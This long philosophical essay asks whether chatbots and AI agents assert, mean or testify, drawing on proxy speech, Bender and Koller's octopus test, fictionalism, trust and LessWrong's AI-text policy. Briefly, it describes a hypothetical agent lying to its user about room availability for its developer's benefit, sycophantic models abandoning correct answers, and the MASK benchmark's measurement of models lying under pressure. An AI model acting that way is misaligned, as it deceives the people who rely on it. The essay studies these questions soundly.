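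If the agent introduces itself as her assistant and writes that she will arrive at one in the morning, she is speaking by proxy in the ordinary way. If it sends "I'll arrive at one" from her account, the hotel doesn't know there is a proxy, so the message fails Ludwig's condition about the audience. The word "I" also works differently. Ludwig notes that if Lewis had said "neither I nor any White House official under me", people would have thought he was talking about himself, whereas "I" in the email refers to the traveller. The agent is more like a ghostwriter whom she allows to send letters she hasn't seen. If she asked it to give her arrival time, she has told the hotel when she will arrive. If it adds on its own initiative that she is allergic to feathers, it is much less clear that she has told the hotel about an allergy.

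An agent may also speak for someone else when it reports back to its user. Suppose its developer has a deal with a hotel chain, and the agent falsely tells the user that every cheaper room is taken. It would be misleading her on someone else's behalf, like the navigation system that sends drivers past coffee shops.

*Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) treats what people do through proxies as an intentional collective act, and examines what the principal and the proxy are each responsible for contributing. This account fits the case of a landlord who sells a house through an estate agent, because both know what they are doing and can answer for their part. With a personal AI agent, the user may be the only one who can answer for anything, including steps she didn't know about.

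**Text posted as one's own.** When someone posts a model's text under his own name, he is the speaker and the model has only helped with the wording. Two parties can produce a text together while only one of them asserts it, as when a speechwriter works with a politician. This answers the worry, discussed by Ferreira in *Technology-mediated communication as co-production between humans and machines*, that such messages are a collaboration. Readers care who is asserting the text because, as the essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* explains, they want a person who publicly asserts something to stake some reputation on it. The poster does this when he checks the text and stands by it. If he posts it unread, he takes a risk with his reputation, but readers can fairly hold him to the text because he gave them no sign that he hadn't read it.

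A person can also act as a proxy for a model, as when he answers a colleague's question by pasting in "Claude said" and a long reply. Carrigan, in *Don’t be a meat proxy for an LLM*, welcomes the term "meat proxy" for people who do this. But there may be no principal whose assertion the person is passing on. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. They also warn against holding people responsible for claims they haven't asserted. Someone who writes "Claude said" vouches for the quotation, but it isn't clear that he also vouches for the claims in it.

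### Quasi-assertion

If nobody vouches for a general chatbot's answer, the proxy account implies that nobody has asserted it. Yet people learn from such answers and complain when the answers are wrong. The philosophers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller call such machine outputs quasi-assertions and quasi-testimony, which serve many of the same functions as human assertion and testimony but differ from them in some respects.

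Freiman and Miller's main argument, which Green and Michel quote, compares two announcements over the same airport loudspeaker, one made by an employee and the other by a computer. The announcements have the same function, passengers gain knowledge from them for the same reason, and hearing them feels the same, so Freiman and Miller see no good reason to count only the employee's as an assertion. Only the employee could be insincere, but they don't think this matters here.

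Green and Michel object that if the argument works, the computer's announcement is simply an assertion, and the word "quasi" is unnecessary. They also point out that the argument assumes anything that functions as an assertion is one, which anyone who thinks assertion requires intentions will deny. Both objections seem fair. The airport example raises a further problem because the airport is the principal in both cases, so the proxy account can explain equally well why the two announcements seem alike.

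We can separate the two accounts only by removing the principal. Suppose the airport closes, but the computer keeps running and correctly announces each aircraft that flies over. A passerby could still learn from the announcements, although the airport no longer exists to assert anything. Quasi-assertion fits this case better than the proxy account does, and it fits general chatbots for the same reason.

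Freiman and Miller also describe an attitude they call quasi-trust. Williams and Bayne report that it differs from mere reliance because it rests on expectations about what the machine ought to do, not just on evidence of its past reliability. A traveller may well think that a chatbot has failed her if it gives the wrong time for her train, even if she can't name anyone who was supposed to get it right. If she predicts dry weather from the evening sky and it rains, she doesn't think the sky has failed her.

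The account's drawback is that it doesn't identify anyone who is committed to the answer. If the traveller asks who will pay for her taxi, learning that she received quasi-testimony doesn't help her. The account also does little to distinguish chatbots from simpler devices, since people learn from a talking thermometer too and expect it to be right.

### Moves in a conversational game

The philosopher Keith Frankish suggests that language models only make moves in a conversational game. On this view, "The last train leaves at 23:40" is a good reply to the traveller's question in roughly the way moving a bishop can be a good reply to an attack on the king. The model's aim, if it has one, is to continue the conversation well, not to get her home. Unlike the idea that users engage in make-believe, this is a claim about what the model is doing, whatever the user thinks.

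Ordinary descriptions of conversation make the idea plausible. Connolly's *Conversations with Chatbots* outlines conversation as an exchange in which people take turns, share a language, and mostly make contributions that make sense and relate to earlier ones. Connolly doubts that chatbots have intentions or beliefs, but they can do all of this, as well as ask for clarification and repair misunderstandings.

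The game account explains the conversational skill that the proxy account leaves out. A chatbot can give a departure time, write a scene for a play and then make a joke, and each may be a good move at that point in the conversation, though the chatbot isn't speaking for a principal in any of them. The account also fits some of the evidence about models. The plan to end a line of poetry with "rabbit" was a goal about the text, not about a reader. Giving up a correct answer when the user objects may also be a good move, if the game rewards agreement more than accuracy.

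But the rules of the game are unclear. If a good move only has to sound right, Frankish's view doesn't explain why developers reward correct answers in post-training, or why users stop consulting a chatbot that is fluent but wrong. If the rules require players to give true answers, defend them and withdraw them when they prove false, playing the game begins to look like asserting. The main difference between Frankish's view and the view that chatbots make assertions would then be what each takes the model to be aiming at.

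The comparison with a game also works less well for agents. When the traveller's agent asks the hotel to keep her room, the agent may only be making a suitable move in an exchange of emails. But the hotel takes the message as a real request, and if it turns another guest away as a result, it will bill the traveller. To explain why she owes the money, we need the proxy account or something like it.

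## How readers supply meaning

A hotel clerk who gets an email from a traveller's agent has to work out what it means before he can hold a room. Readers do this with every text, whoever wrote it. Some critics of language models think that a model's text has no meaning to work out, and that a clerk who finds a request in a model's email has supplied it himself.

### The octopus test

The best-known argument for this view comes from two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people can use them to evoke:

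M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language, I is the set of intents, and M contains the pair (e, i) if people can use e to evoke i. Understanding an utterance is getting from e to i. A listener first works out what the words conventionally mean, then uses what she knows about the speaker and the situation to infer the intent. Bender and Koller contrast meaning with form, the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Their argument is:

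1. A language model learns only from form.
2. Meaning, whether conventional or intended, connects form to something outside language.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information for a learner to discover this connection.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning, however much text it trains on.

To illustrate it, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

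As long as they only chat about their day, A may not notice anything wrong. Then she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did when A wrote about similar things. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus must fail at this point. They put a similar question to GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

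Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller expected that a learner without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, but models can respond to new messages without memorising a reply to each. A defender of their argument could still say that a chatbot only recombines what people have written about bears, so the argument depends on whether form contains too little information about the world.

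### What form reveals about the world

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the octopus example is strongest if a representation can be about something only through causal or informational links to the world. But a map can represent a town partly by sharing its structure, and the relations between words in text may similarly mirror the relations between things.

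Suppose the octopus has learned to predict Finnish text and then finds three piles of photographs, of cats, dogs and planes. It doesn't know which pile goes with "kissa", which with "koira" and which with "lentokone". But it can measure how different the piles look and how differently people use the words:

| Photographs | Difference | Words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 1 | "kissa" and "koira" | 1 |
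| Cats and planes | 5 | "kissa" and "lentokone" | 5 |
| Dogs and planes | 4 | "koira" and "lentokone" | 4 |

It can now look for the matching π that minimises the total mismatch over all pairs of piles:

Σ (X_ij − Y_π(i)π(j))²

Here X_ij is the difference between piles i and j, and Y_π(i)π(j) is the difference between the words matched with them. If the octopus correctly matches cats with "kissa", dogs with "koira" and planes with "lentokone", the mismatch is 0. If it swaps the words for cats and dogs, the mismatch is 2. But if cats and dogs were equally different from planes in both sets, the swap would also give a mismatch of 0, and the octopus couldn't tell which matching was right.

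Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, tried this with real image and text models. Ten kinds of thing can be matched in 3,628,800 ways, and a random matching gets 10% of the kinds right on average. The best results were 80% on one collection of images and 100% on another, using an image model trained without any text. Accuracy fell as the number of kinds grew, and the method can't work for concepts that don't appear in pictures, such as freedom of speech. People had also sorted the images into kinds beforehand, and when a program did the sorting instead, the best accuracy was 51%.

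Bender and Koller had said that a model trained on form must fail a similar test, in which it gets a pile of photos with no connection to its text and has to find what "cute" refers to in one of them. Schnaus and colleagues' results suggest that text contains some information about what ordinary nouns refer to, though they didn't show that a model can pass this test, and their own program found the matchings, not a language model. The results also make it hard to believe in a language like Hattiangadi and Schoubye's English*, which has the same statistical patterns as English but very different meanings. Such a language may be possible, but it would be a remarkable coincidence.

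Bender and Koller conceded that their conclusion would be in doubt if a program trained on unpaired texts in two languages learned to translate as accurately as one trained on translations. They also accepted that collections of computer code include tests that specify what a program should output for a given input, which could give a suitable learner part of the code's meaning. Their argument doesn't apply to models trained on tasks beyond predicting text. Post-training on ratings and checked outcomes seems to be such a task, so the first premise doesn't describe today's chatbots.

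None of this shows that the octopus intends to tell A anything. It could learn which object is a coconut and still send its messages only because they fit the pattern.

### Whether readers do all the work

Bender and Koller think the octopus fools A because of how she interprets its messages. She assumes that her correspondent has communicative intents, because people who produce English sentences usually do. She gives the words their English meaning and then works out what B must have meant by them. In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots", warned that people tend "to impute meaning where there is none". In a 2024 lecture, *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology*, Bender went further and said that readers do "all of the work" when a computer appears to use language as people do.

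It helps to separate three claims:

- Readers project meaning onto a model's text by imagining someone who meant something by it.
- Readers *only* project it, so the text has no meaning of its own.
- Projection is enough for communication.

There is good evidence that readers project meaning. Bender cites a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which people attributed personalities to moving shapes and made up stories about them. But Bender also notes that we imagine a mind behind texts by people we have never met. So the fact that we imagine one behind a chatbot's text can't show that the text has no meaning of its own.

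Readers also don't seem to supply all of the meaning. Suppose the octopus replies to A with instructions for a better knot, and her catapult then throws twice as far. A connected the word "rope" with actual rope, but she had never heard of the knot and learned it from the reply. The octopus selected that information from messages it had overheard, which it could do without intending anything.

Bender also allows that simpler machines can represent people's intent, rather than only having intent projected onto them by readers. A sign that reads "Dogs must be carried" has no intent of its own but represents the intent of the people who put it up. A calculator represents people's intent to provide accurate answers. Bender lists intents for an early flight-enquiry system too, such as providing information about flights from its database. A rail chatbot that reads the timetable seems more like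 this system than like the octopus. On this approach, its reply about the 23:40 train may represent the company's intent to inform passengers, even if its jokes don't represent anyone's intent.

### The poem on the beach

Literary critics were arguing about text without an author long before chatbots became common. In "Against Theory" (1982), Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined someone walking along a beach who finds a stanza by Wordsworth in the sand. A wave then washes up and leaves the next stanza below it. The walker has to conclude either that some agent is writing the poem, perhaps Wordsworth's ghost, or that the marks are an accident. Knapp and Michaels held that accidental marks only resemble words. In their view, if the walker read the first stanza without thinking about an author, he had assumed one without noticing. *What if?*, a response to Michaels, notes that he has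 returned to the example in many of his later works.

In the original essay, a submarine then surfaces, and people in lab coats celebrate the success of their experiment. The walker changes his mind again, because the poem now has authors. Chatbots also have designers, and Wheeler uses the designers' intentions to distinguish ChatGPT's answers from the accidental writing on the beach. But the people in the submarine presumably chose the poem, whereas nobody at the rail company chose the sentence "The last train leaves at 23:40". The chatbot's reply therefore falls somewhere between an accidental poem and a deliberately chosen one.

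Roland Barthes rejected the author's authority in "The Death of the Author" (1967). He described a text as a tissue of quotations drawn from the whole culture, which come together in the reader and not in the writer. This sounds a lot like the output of a language model. But Barthes was writing about literature, where having many readings can be valuable. A traveller who wants to know which train to catch has no use for a reply she can read in any way she likes.

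Jacques Derrida argued in the early 1970s that writing must be able to work when its author is absent or dead. We can read a shopping list after the person who wrote it has forgotten what it was for, because its words can be used again on other occasions. He didn't deny that writers have intentions, only that their intentions fully control what a text does. But a text whose author has died still had an author. Bender quotes the philosopher Paul Ricœur, who thought that writing stretches and complicates the tie between speaker and text but doesn't abolish it. Derrida's point shows that an intention needn't be present when someone reads the text, but leaves open whether there must have been one at some point.

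A compromise is to interpret a text by constructing a hypothetical author. Alexander Nehamas distinguished the historical writer from a "postulated author", the agent we imagine in order to explain the text as a whole. Jerrold Levinson identified a literary work's meaning with the best hypothesis a suitably informed reader could form about what its author meant. On views like these, a reader can be wrong about a text even if she can't find out what the writer actually intended.

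Levinson's approach to interpretation works well for chatbots. Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot about tonight's trains and it replies, "the last train leaves at 23:40". She can ask what a competent clerk would mean by that sentence. If she thinks the line is closing for good, she has misread the reply, even if the model meant nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of ersatz meaning doesn't allow for misreadings of this kind. But Levinson was describing how to interpret the work of real authors. The clerk in this example is imaginary, and although imagining one gives the traveller a standard for reading the sentence, it doesn't mean that anyone has told her something.

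Language models revived the dispute. In 2023 *Critical Inquiry* collected responses to it in an online forum, *Again Theory*, including Hannes Bajohr's "When in Doubt, Go to the Beach". According to *Do LLMs normalise or idealise?*, the critic Ryan Heuser rejects both the stochastic parrots argument and Knapp and Michaels's view, and thinks we can recognise what is absurd about generated texts without appealing to authorial intention. Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, argues that the meaning models calculate can look like the meaning of human language but has a fundamentally different place in our world.

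### Make-believe with a chatbot

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but thinks that users are usually playing a game of make-believe rather than being deluded.

The idea comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton, for whom something is fictional in a game if the players are supposed to imagine it. A prop is an object that helps determine what they should imagine. A stage dagger makes it fictional that Brutus is holding a real dagger, and a banana could do the same, whatever its grower intended. Walton also imagined cracks in a rock that happened to spell out a story about three bears, and thought we could enjoy it much as we enjoy other stories. On Mallory's account, the rail chatbot's sentence is a prop, and the traveller imagines that a character is telling her when the train leaves.

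Mallory supports this by reinterpreting a story about ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum created in the 1960s that imitated a therapist, mostly by repeating what people typed and asking questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him develop it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that even a simple program could cause delusions in normal people. Mallory points out that if the secretary had believed the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. She may have been more like someone who cries at a play, and wanted privacy.

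People can learn facts through make-believe. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where Crotone is. Mallory explains our use of pocket calculators in the same way. We pretend to ask one a question, and we can rely on the answer because the marks on its display systematically match the correct results. We can play a similar game with a Ouija board, but we can't learn from its messages because they have no such connection with the facts. When the traveller later tells a friend, "The chatbot says the last train is at 23:40", the friend can ignore the pretence and still use the information.

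Williams and Bayne object that this account treats chatbots like calculators, although chatbots seem much closer to making assertions. Mallory accepts that the account doesn't treat large language models as special. On Mallory's view, newer chatbots are more convincing characters, just as the characters in modern video games are more convincing than Pac-Man, but they are all fictional. This reply explains why chatbots seem more like speakers, but not why they are so much better at doing what speakers do. If the traveller asks "Are you sure?", the rail chatbot may check the timetable again and correct its answer. A doll can't change its part in the game in response to a child's question, and a calculator can't explain its result.

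Mallory also considers too few options. We have to choose between delusion and make-believe only if the outputs are meaningless. If design or public language gives the words their ordinary meaning, the traveller can read an English sentence without believing or imagining that someone wrote it. If a help page doesn't make clear whether a person or a program is answering, she can still understand "23:40", and it would be odd if she couldn't tell whether she was pretending until she found out. Make-believe better describes someone who confides in ELIZA than someone who looks up a train time.

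In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds also use the idea of pretence, but in their account the model plays the part. They suggest that we can use words like "believes" and "intends" for the character it plays without applying them literally to the system. They partly rely on a comparison with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object at the start, but a model may give answers that are consistent with one another without having chosen an object. If we ask it to reveal the object several times from the same point in the game, it may name a different one each time.

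In such a game there is no fact about what the model had in mind, so a user who thinks it was hiding a particular object is projecting. In other conversations, a user may be right to assume that the model has already chosen what to write about. G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models settle on a topic before they write the first word of an answer, at least for some open-ended requests.

### How people respond to the supposed speaker

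People will attribute intentions to machines even in written stories. In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), the philosopher Markus Kneer compared people's judgements about a robot and a human who deceive someone. Participants attributed an intention to deceive to the robot, and they were about as willing to call its statement a lie as they were a human's. This shows that ordinary people don't reserve the concept of lying for humans. But people could say that a robot in a story lied and still doubt that a real chatbot intends to deceive anyone.

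Other experiments keep the text the same and change only who seems to have written it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine such studies with 6,282 people. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a response. Some thought another participant was writing it, and others thought an AI was. An AI wrote all the responses, but participants rated them as more empathic when they believed a human had written them.

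*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the first study with a different model. Each effect size in the table is the difference between the two groups' average ratings, divided by the standard deviation. "Shared warmth" combines ratings of mutual warmth, energy and trust.

| | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 725 | 272 |
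| Model that wrote the responses | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Effect of the human label on empathy | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Effect of the human label on shared warmth | 0.43 | 0.37 |

These effects are fairly small, and in the replication both groups rated the responses above 8 out of 10 for empathy on average. People can evidently find a message comforting without thinking a person wrote it. But in the main research, Rubin and colleagues found that people gave lower ratings even to responses labeled as human if they suspected the supposed writer had used AI. Zhao didn't find a significant effect of this kind, but the replication was much smaller.

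The label mattered most for messages that expressed shared feelings or care. In Zhao's replication, it had no statistically significant effect on how well people thought the writer understood them. This suggests that readers take the words to mean much the same thing whoever wrote them, but draw different conclusions about what the writer feels. "I'm so sorry you went through that" has the same sentence meaning under both labels, but with a human label it is also evidence that somebody is sorry.

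These results count against the idea that people are generally deluded about chatbots. If participants had automatically believed that a caring person was behind any fluent message, the label should have made no difference. The results fit Mallory's account better, since imagining that someone cares is usually less comforting than believing it. But they also fit the simpler view that people understand the words but doubt that there are feelings behind them.

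### Whether projection is enough for communication

Perez Leon (2024), in *Do Language Models Communicate?*, draws on Derrida to argue that communication doesn't require communicative intent, which is often absent or unreliable even between people. On this account, understanding is finding the best interpretation, so models could be said to communicate. The legal scholars Collins and Skover make a related claim about free speech in the United States, arguing that the law should protect what machines produce because of its value to the people who receive it. For them, what matters is whether a receiver experiences it as meaningful. *Against Theory, now with bots!* opposes their theory and argues that Knapp and Michaels had already set out this debate in 1982.

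A law could protect people's access to useful text without assuming that anyone communicated it, just as it could protect their access to thermometers. But defining communication by the reader's experience is too broad, since even a trail left by ants would count if someone read it as a message.

Projection also can't explain how a reader misunderstands a reply. *Pragmatics beyond Humans* (2026) describes how models can process ever more text while sharing less and less of their users' situation. Suppose the traveller has walked to another station since her last message. The chatbot's "last train" leaves from the old station, but she thinks it means the one from her new station. If the reply meant whatever she projected onto it, she would have understood it correctly, and misunderstanding couldn't explain why she missed the train. To say she misunderstood it, we need something besides her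 own reading, such as the earlier conversation, the timetable the chatbot used or an intention behind the reply.

When a traveller asks a language model when the last train leaves, her interpretation of the answer plays a part in communication but isn't enough for it. Communication in the broad biological sense also requires a working link between the answer and the timetable, and communication in Grice's sense further requires an intention for her to recognise. She could project just as much meaning onto a Ouija board's answer, even though it would have nothing to do with when the train leaves.

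## Trust in what models say

A traveller can understand "The last train leaves at 23:40" without knowing whether to believe it. If a clerk told her this, she could take his word for it, but if she read it on a departure board, she would be relying on the board much as she relies on a thermometer. Almotahari describes this contrast using the philosopher Edward Craig's terms "informant" and "indicator". An informant tells you something, while you learn something from an indicator by observing it. The same person can be both, since a clerk who looks at the clock and runs towards platform 2 indicates that a train is about to leave without telling anyone.

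### Assurance and evidence

Philosophers disagree about why we can gain knowledge by taking someone's word. On the evidence view, a statement is a sign of a fact, as smoke is a sign of fire. What a station clerk says about a train gives us reason to believe it because clerks are usually right about such things.

Richard Moran rejected this view in "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005). He argued that evidence normally loses its value when someone produces it on purpose. Footprints in a flower bed no longer show a detective where a suspect walked once she learns that he arranged them. But the clerk makes his statement on purpose, and the traveller would think less of it if she learned he was talking in his sleep. Moran concluded that telling gives a hearer a different kind of reason for belief than evidence does. The speaker assures her that what he says is true and takes responsibility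 for it, and she believes him because of that.

Jennifer Lackey objected that an assurance from an unreliable speaker is worthless as a guide to the truth. Someone who overhears the clerk also seems to learn the time just as well as the traveller does, though the clerk gave the eavesdropper no assurance. Both points suggest that whether a listener gains knowledge depends mostly on the speaker's reliability. The assurance view is better at explaining why the traveller, but not the eavesdropper, can complain to the clerk if the clerk was wrong.

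If chatbots don't assert anything, that matters little on the evidence view, because the traveller can still treat a reliable reply as a sign of when the train leaves. On the assurance view, she lacks the reason for belief that being told would give her, unless the company has given its assurance through the chatbot.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also ask whether wrongly thinking that a chatbot asserts things undermines people's justification for relying on it. That seems to depend on why they rely on it. A traveller who has spent months checking the times a chatbot gives would still be justified in relying on them after learning that nobody asserted them, but a traveller who believed them only because "somebody must have said so" would not.

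Language models learn from a great deal of human testimony, but *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that they inherit the artifacts of testimony without the standing of a testifier. The training texts support a model's answers only if the corrections that kept people accurate survive the training. The paper predicts that the general patterns of what people say will survive more consistently than information about who said it, where it came from and what counts against it. A model might therefore reproduce a departure time that appears on hundreds of web pages but lose the single notice that withdrew it.

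### Models as instruments

The essay collection *Communicating with AI* includes Fintan Mallory's chapter "Large Language Models are Stochastic Measuring Devices" and Andy Egan and Tim Sundell's "Learning from Machines". In its description of the book, Oxford University Press asks whether chatbots are partners in communication or instruments that measure and model language.

If a model is an instrument, we need to know what it measures. A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature. The output of a model that has only been pre-trained depends on its training texts and the prompt, so it most naturally measures how people would continue the passage. The traveller could learn about trains from it, but only to the extent that people write accurately about them. A chatbot that reads the live timetable is a better instrument for her purpose, because its answer changes when the timetable does.

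"Stochastic" means involving chance, as when software samples each token. One can average several readings from a noisy set of scales, and the traveller could similarly ask her question in ten new chats. If nine replies give 23:40 and one gives 23:10, she can dismiss the odd one as noise. But scales that always add two kilos will also give consistent readings, and a model that learned an expired timetable may give the same wrong time in all ten chats.

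Relying on an instrument requires evidence that it works, but trusting a person may not. In *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation*, Simion and Willard-Kyle (2024) argue that we are entitled by default to trust someone to do what a norm in force requires of them. A traveller can trust a clerk she has never met to give the right time, because his job requires it. They also wrote the chapter on explainability and trustworthiness in *Communicating with AI*.

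Their principle would apply to a chatbot only if some norm required the chatbot to be accurate, and it is disputed whether any norm of assertion applies to models. At an enquiry desk, the obvious norm applies to the rail company, so the traveller may be entitled to trust the company to provide a chatbot that works. If she used a general chatbot with no clear principal, she would have to rely on its track record.

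*Trust, Explainability and AI* argues that the kinds of trust appropriate for AI don't require explanations. Many people say that AI systems must be able to explain themselves before we can trust them, which the paper finds plausible only for kinds of trust that aren't appropriate for AI. Its argument fits the way people use thermometers, which few of them could explain.

### An instrument that argues back

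Unlike a thermometer, a language model can be asked to justify its output. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that beliefs from such systems are neither testimony-based nor instrument-based, and proposes a third class of "technology-based beliefs". But a new category is only useful if it tells us what to check, and the older ones may still do that.

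Suppose the traveller asks "Are you sure?" and the chatbot answers, "Yes, I'm certain." This adds little, because it is a second reading from the same instrument, and whatever caused an error in the first could cause one in the second. If the chatbot links to the timetable instead, she can check the time herself without trusting the chatbot about it. She doesn't have to take the chatbot's word in either case, so a chatbot that produces arguments can still be an instrument. Its arguments are useful when they lead to something she can check.

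A good thermometer gives the same reading whatever the observer hopes to see, but a sycophantic model shifts its answers towards the opinion the user expresses. A traveller therefore gets a less biased answer by asking "When does the last train leave?" than by asking "The last train leaves at ten past midnight, doesn't it?"

Another difficulty is deciding when to believe a model's answers. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. One strategy is to listen for signs of ignorance, such as hesitation or misused vocabulary, but a chatbot can be wrong in fluent, expert-sounding prose. Another is to generalise from a source's record. A thermometer that is right at 15 degrees is probably right at 16, but a chatbot that is right about trains may be wrong about the connecting bus.

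*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) recommends treating AI, where appropriate, as if it were a human testifier when working out its place in social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge from one another. This is a sensible modelling device because it lets us ask how competent a chatbot is, and whether it reports what its states indicate, before we settle whether it has beliefs. But it could mislead us about who is answerable for an error, because the model, unlike a human testifier, may not be.

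According to *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), people treat chatbots as informants about facts and reasoning, then dismiss what the same chatbots say about their inner states. The paper objects that people withdraw this trust exactly where it would create moral obligations. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives a reason for withdrawing it. In 2022 a Google engineer published conversations in which the company's LaMDA model described a deep fear of being switched off. But a company can use the same methods to train a model to sound conscious or to deny being conscious, so either kind of statement is weak evidence until someone has checked what it is linked to.

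If we treat a chatbot's statements as evidence, it seems reasonable to treat its claims about train times differently from its reports of fear. We can check departure times against the trains, but nobody knows how to check a report of fear in the same way. However, someone who takes a chatbot's word about facts out of respect for it as a speaker is inconsistent if they don't also take its word about its feelings.

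### Text with no inquiring mind behind it

The 2025 essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, by the blogger TsviBT, argues that readers care mainly about the thinking that produced a text. If two people publish identical words after thinking in different ways, a reader should respond to them differently, because she could learn different things by questioning them. TsviBT holds that a language model's text has no such thinking behind it. Nobody is mulling over the contradictions, gathering new information or changing position over several essays, so a reader who engages with the text is interacting with nothing.

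TsviBT's essay gives reasons that concern communities as well as individual readers. Suppose David wants to expel Alice from a group because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their views from Eve, David has only one witness. People can discover this by asking Carol and Bob how they know. The essay describes model text as unsourced summaries of a rough consensus, which hide such shared sources and can be mistaken for independent agreement.

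TsviBT also argues against posting model text. If the text contains surprising claims that the poster hasn't investigated, they don't know enough to post them. If they have investigated the claims, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to post it.

Some replies disputed the claim about thinking. One commenter pointed out that GPT-5, given a hard scientific task, wrote code, corrected itself and could look things up, which looks like an investigation. TsviBT answered that models lack the kind of investigation that produces new and interesting concepts. On this view, they may well have the mental states needed for grammar or for facts about Baghdad, but not the deeper processes that generate concepts. Another commenter thought that this used "investigate" in a private sense, and that models do sometimes look for new concepts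 when pushed. That criticism has become stronger since, because in 2026 AI systems proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. It is hard to maintain that the systems found those proofs without any inquiry, even if it was unlike a person's.

Another reply separated texts by how much they depend on their source. A 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, would be just as valuable if a model had produced it, since anyone can verify it, but a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of abuses they witnessed would lose all its value. A reader needs testimony when she can't check a claim herself and the speaker was in a position to know. The rail chatbot's reply falls between the two examples, because the user can check the timetable but asked the chatbot to avoid having to.

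Other commenters thought the norm against posting model text as one's own didn't depend on any theory of models. One wrote that even if models have minds, their text is not the poster's testimony. Another compared posting model text to hiring a ghostwriter to expand a rough draft, which used to cause less trouble because ghostwriters cost much more.

LessWrong, where much of this discussion took place, based its rules on that weaker claim. Under its earlier policy, the forum barred first-time writers from submitting any AI text and told established users not to post it unedited or lightly edited. It advised users to spend at least one minute per 50 words and to leave out anything they couldn't verify. They also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant, which in practice amounted to a ban that moderators enforced unevenly.

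When LessWrong announced its later policy, it credited TsviBT's essay but said that the norm doesn't depend on confidence that models lack the relevant mental elements. It is enough that the poster didn't produce the text. If a reader asks why the poster is confident of a claim, the poster may have to admit that he didn't write the sentence and isn't confident of it. Posters must now put model text in a labelled block, including text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. The rule doesn't cover text that a model lightly edited or a person's own account of what he found with a model's help. Software rejects posts that score too high on a test for unlabelled AI text.

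The hard cases are posts written partly by a person and partly by a model. A well-known contributor said he dictates a draft, has a model tidy it in his own style and then edits the result. He proposed a simpler standard, under which the author stands by the content as fully as if he had written it. The moderators agreed that this was roughly the right aim and were happy with his posts. But they didn't trust people to judge their own posts, because even experienced users too often misjudged them. One moderator cared less about false statements beginning with "I" than about the implied promise that each sentence was worth reading. The policy protects readers' ability to hold a person to what he posts, so it would make sense even if every model were highly reliable.

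### Lying and bullshit

Someone who takes a speaker's word relies on the speaker's honesty as well as competence. On the usual definition, a person lies if they assert something they believe to be false, and many philosophers add that they must intend to deceive. A system that can't assert anything therefore can't lie in the strict sense.

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to OpenAI's chatbot in "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024). They distinguished soft bullshit, produced without concern for the truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do. They held that ChatGPT produced at least the soft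 kind, because its designers had built it to write convincing text. They also thought "hallucination" was a misleading name for its errors.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that the 2024 claim confuses how a text appears with what someone means by it, and would reserve the label "bullshit" for simulated authority that has no grounding. The 2024 claim is now best read as a description of early chatbots. Developers have since trained models on checked answers and connected them to search and live data, so a general indifference to truth no longer describes how the systems work. Researchers can measure whether a particular model's statements match what it represents as true.

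The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, compares two answers from the same model. Researchers first ask a neutral question to find out what the model treats as true, then ask about the same matter in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as doing publicity for a company with something to hide. If the second answer contradicts the first, it counts as a lie. A model that consistently gives the wrong time for a train is inaccurate but, by this test, honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was honest most often, in about 47% of cases, and Grok 2 lied in 63%. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

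These models are several generations old, so the figures don't describe current ones. The method is also limited because the neutral answer is itself an output, and a model instructed to play a publicist may be closer to an actor than to a liar. That distinction matters less to a customer who doesn't know about the instructions and believes what she reads.

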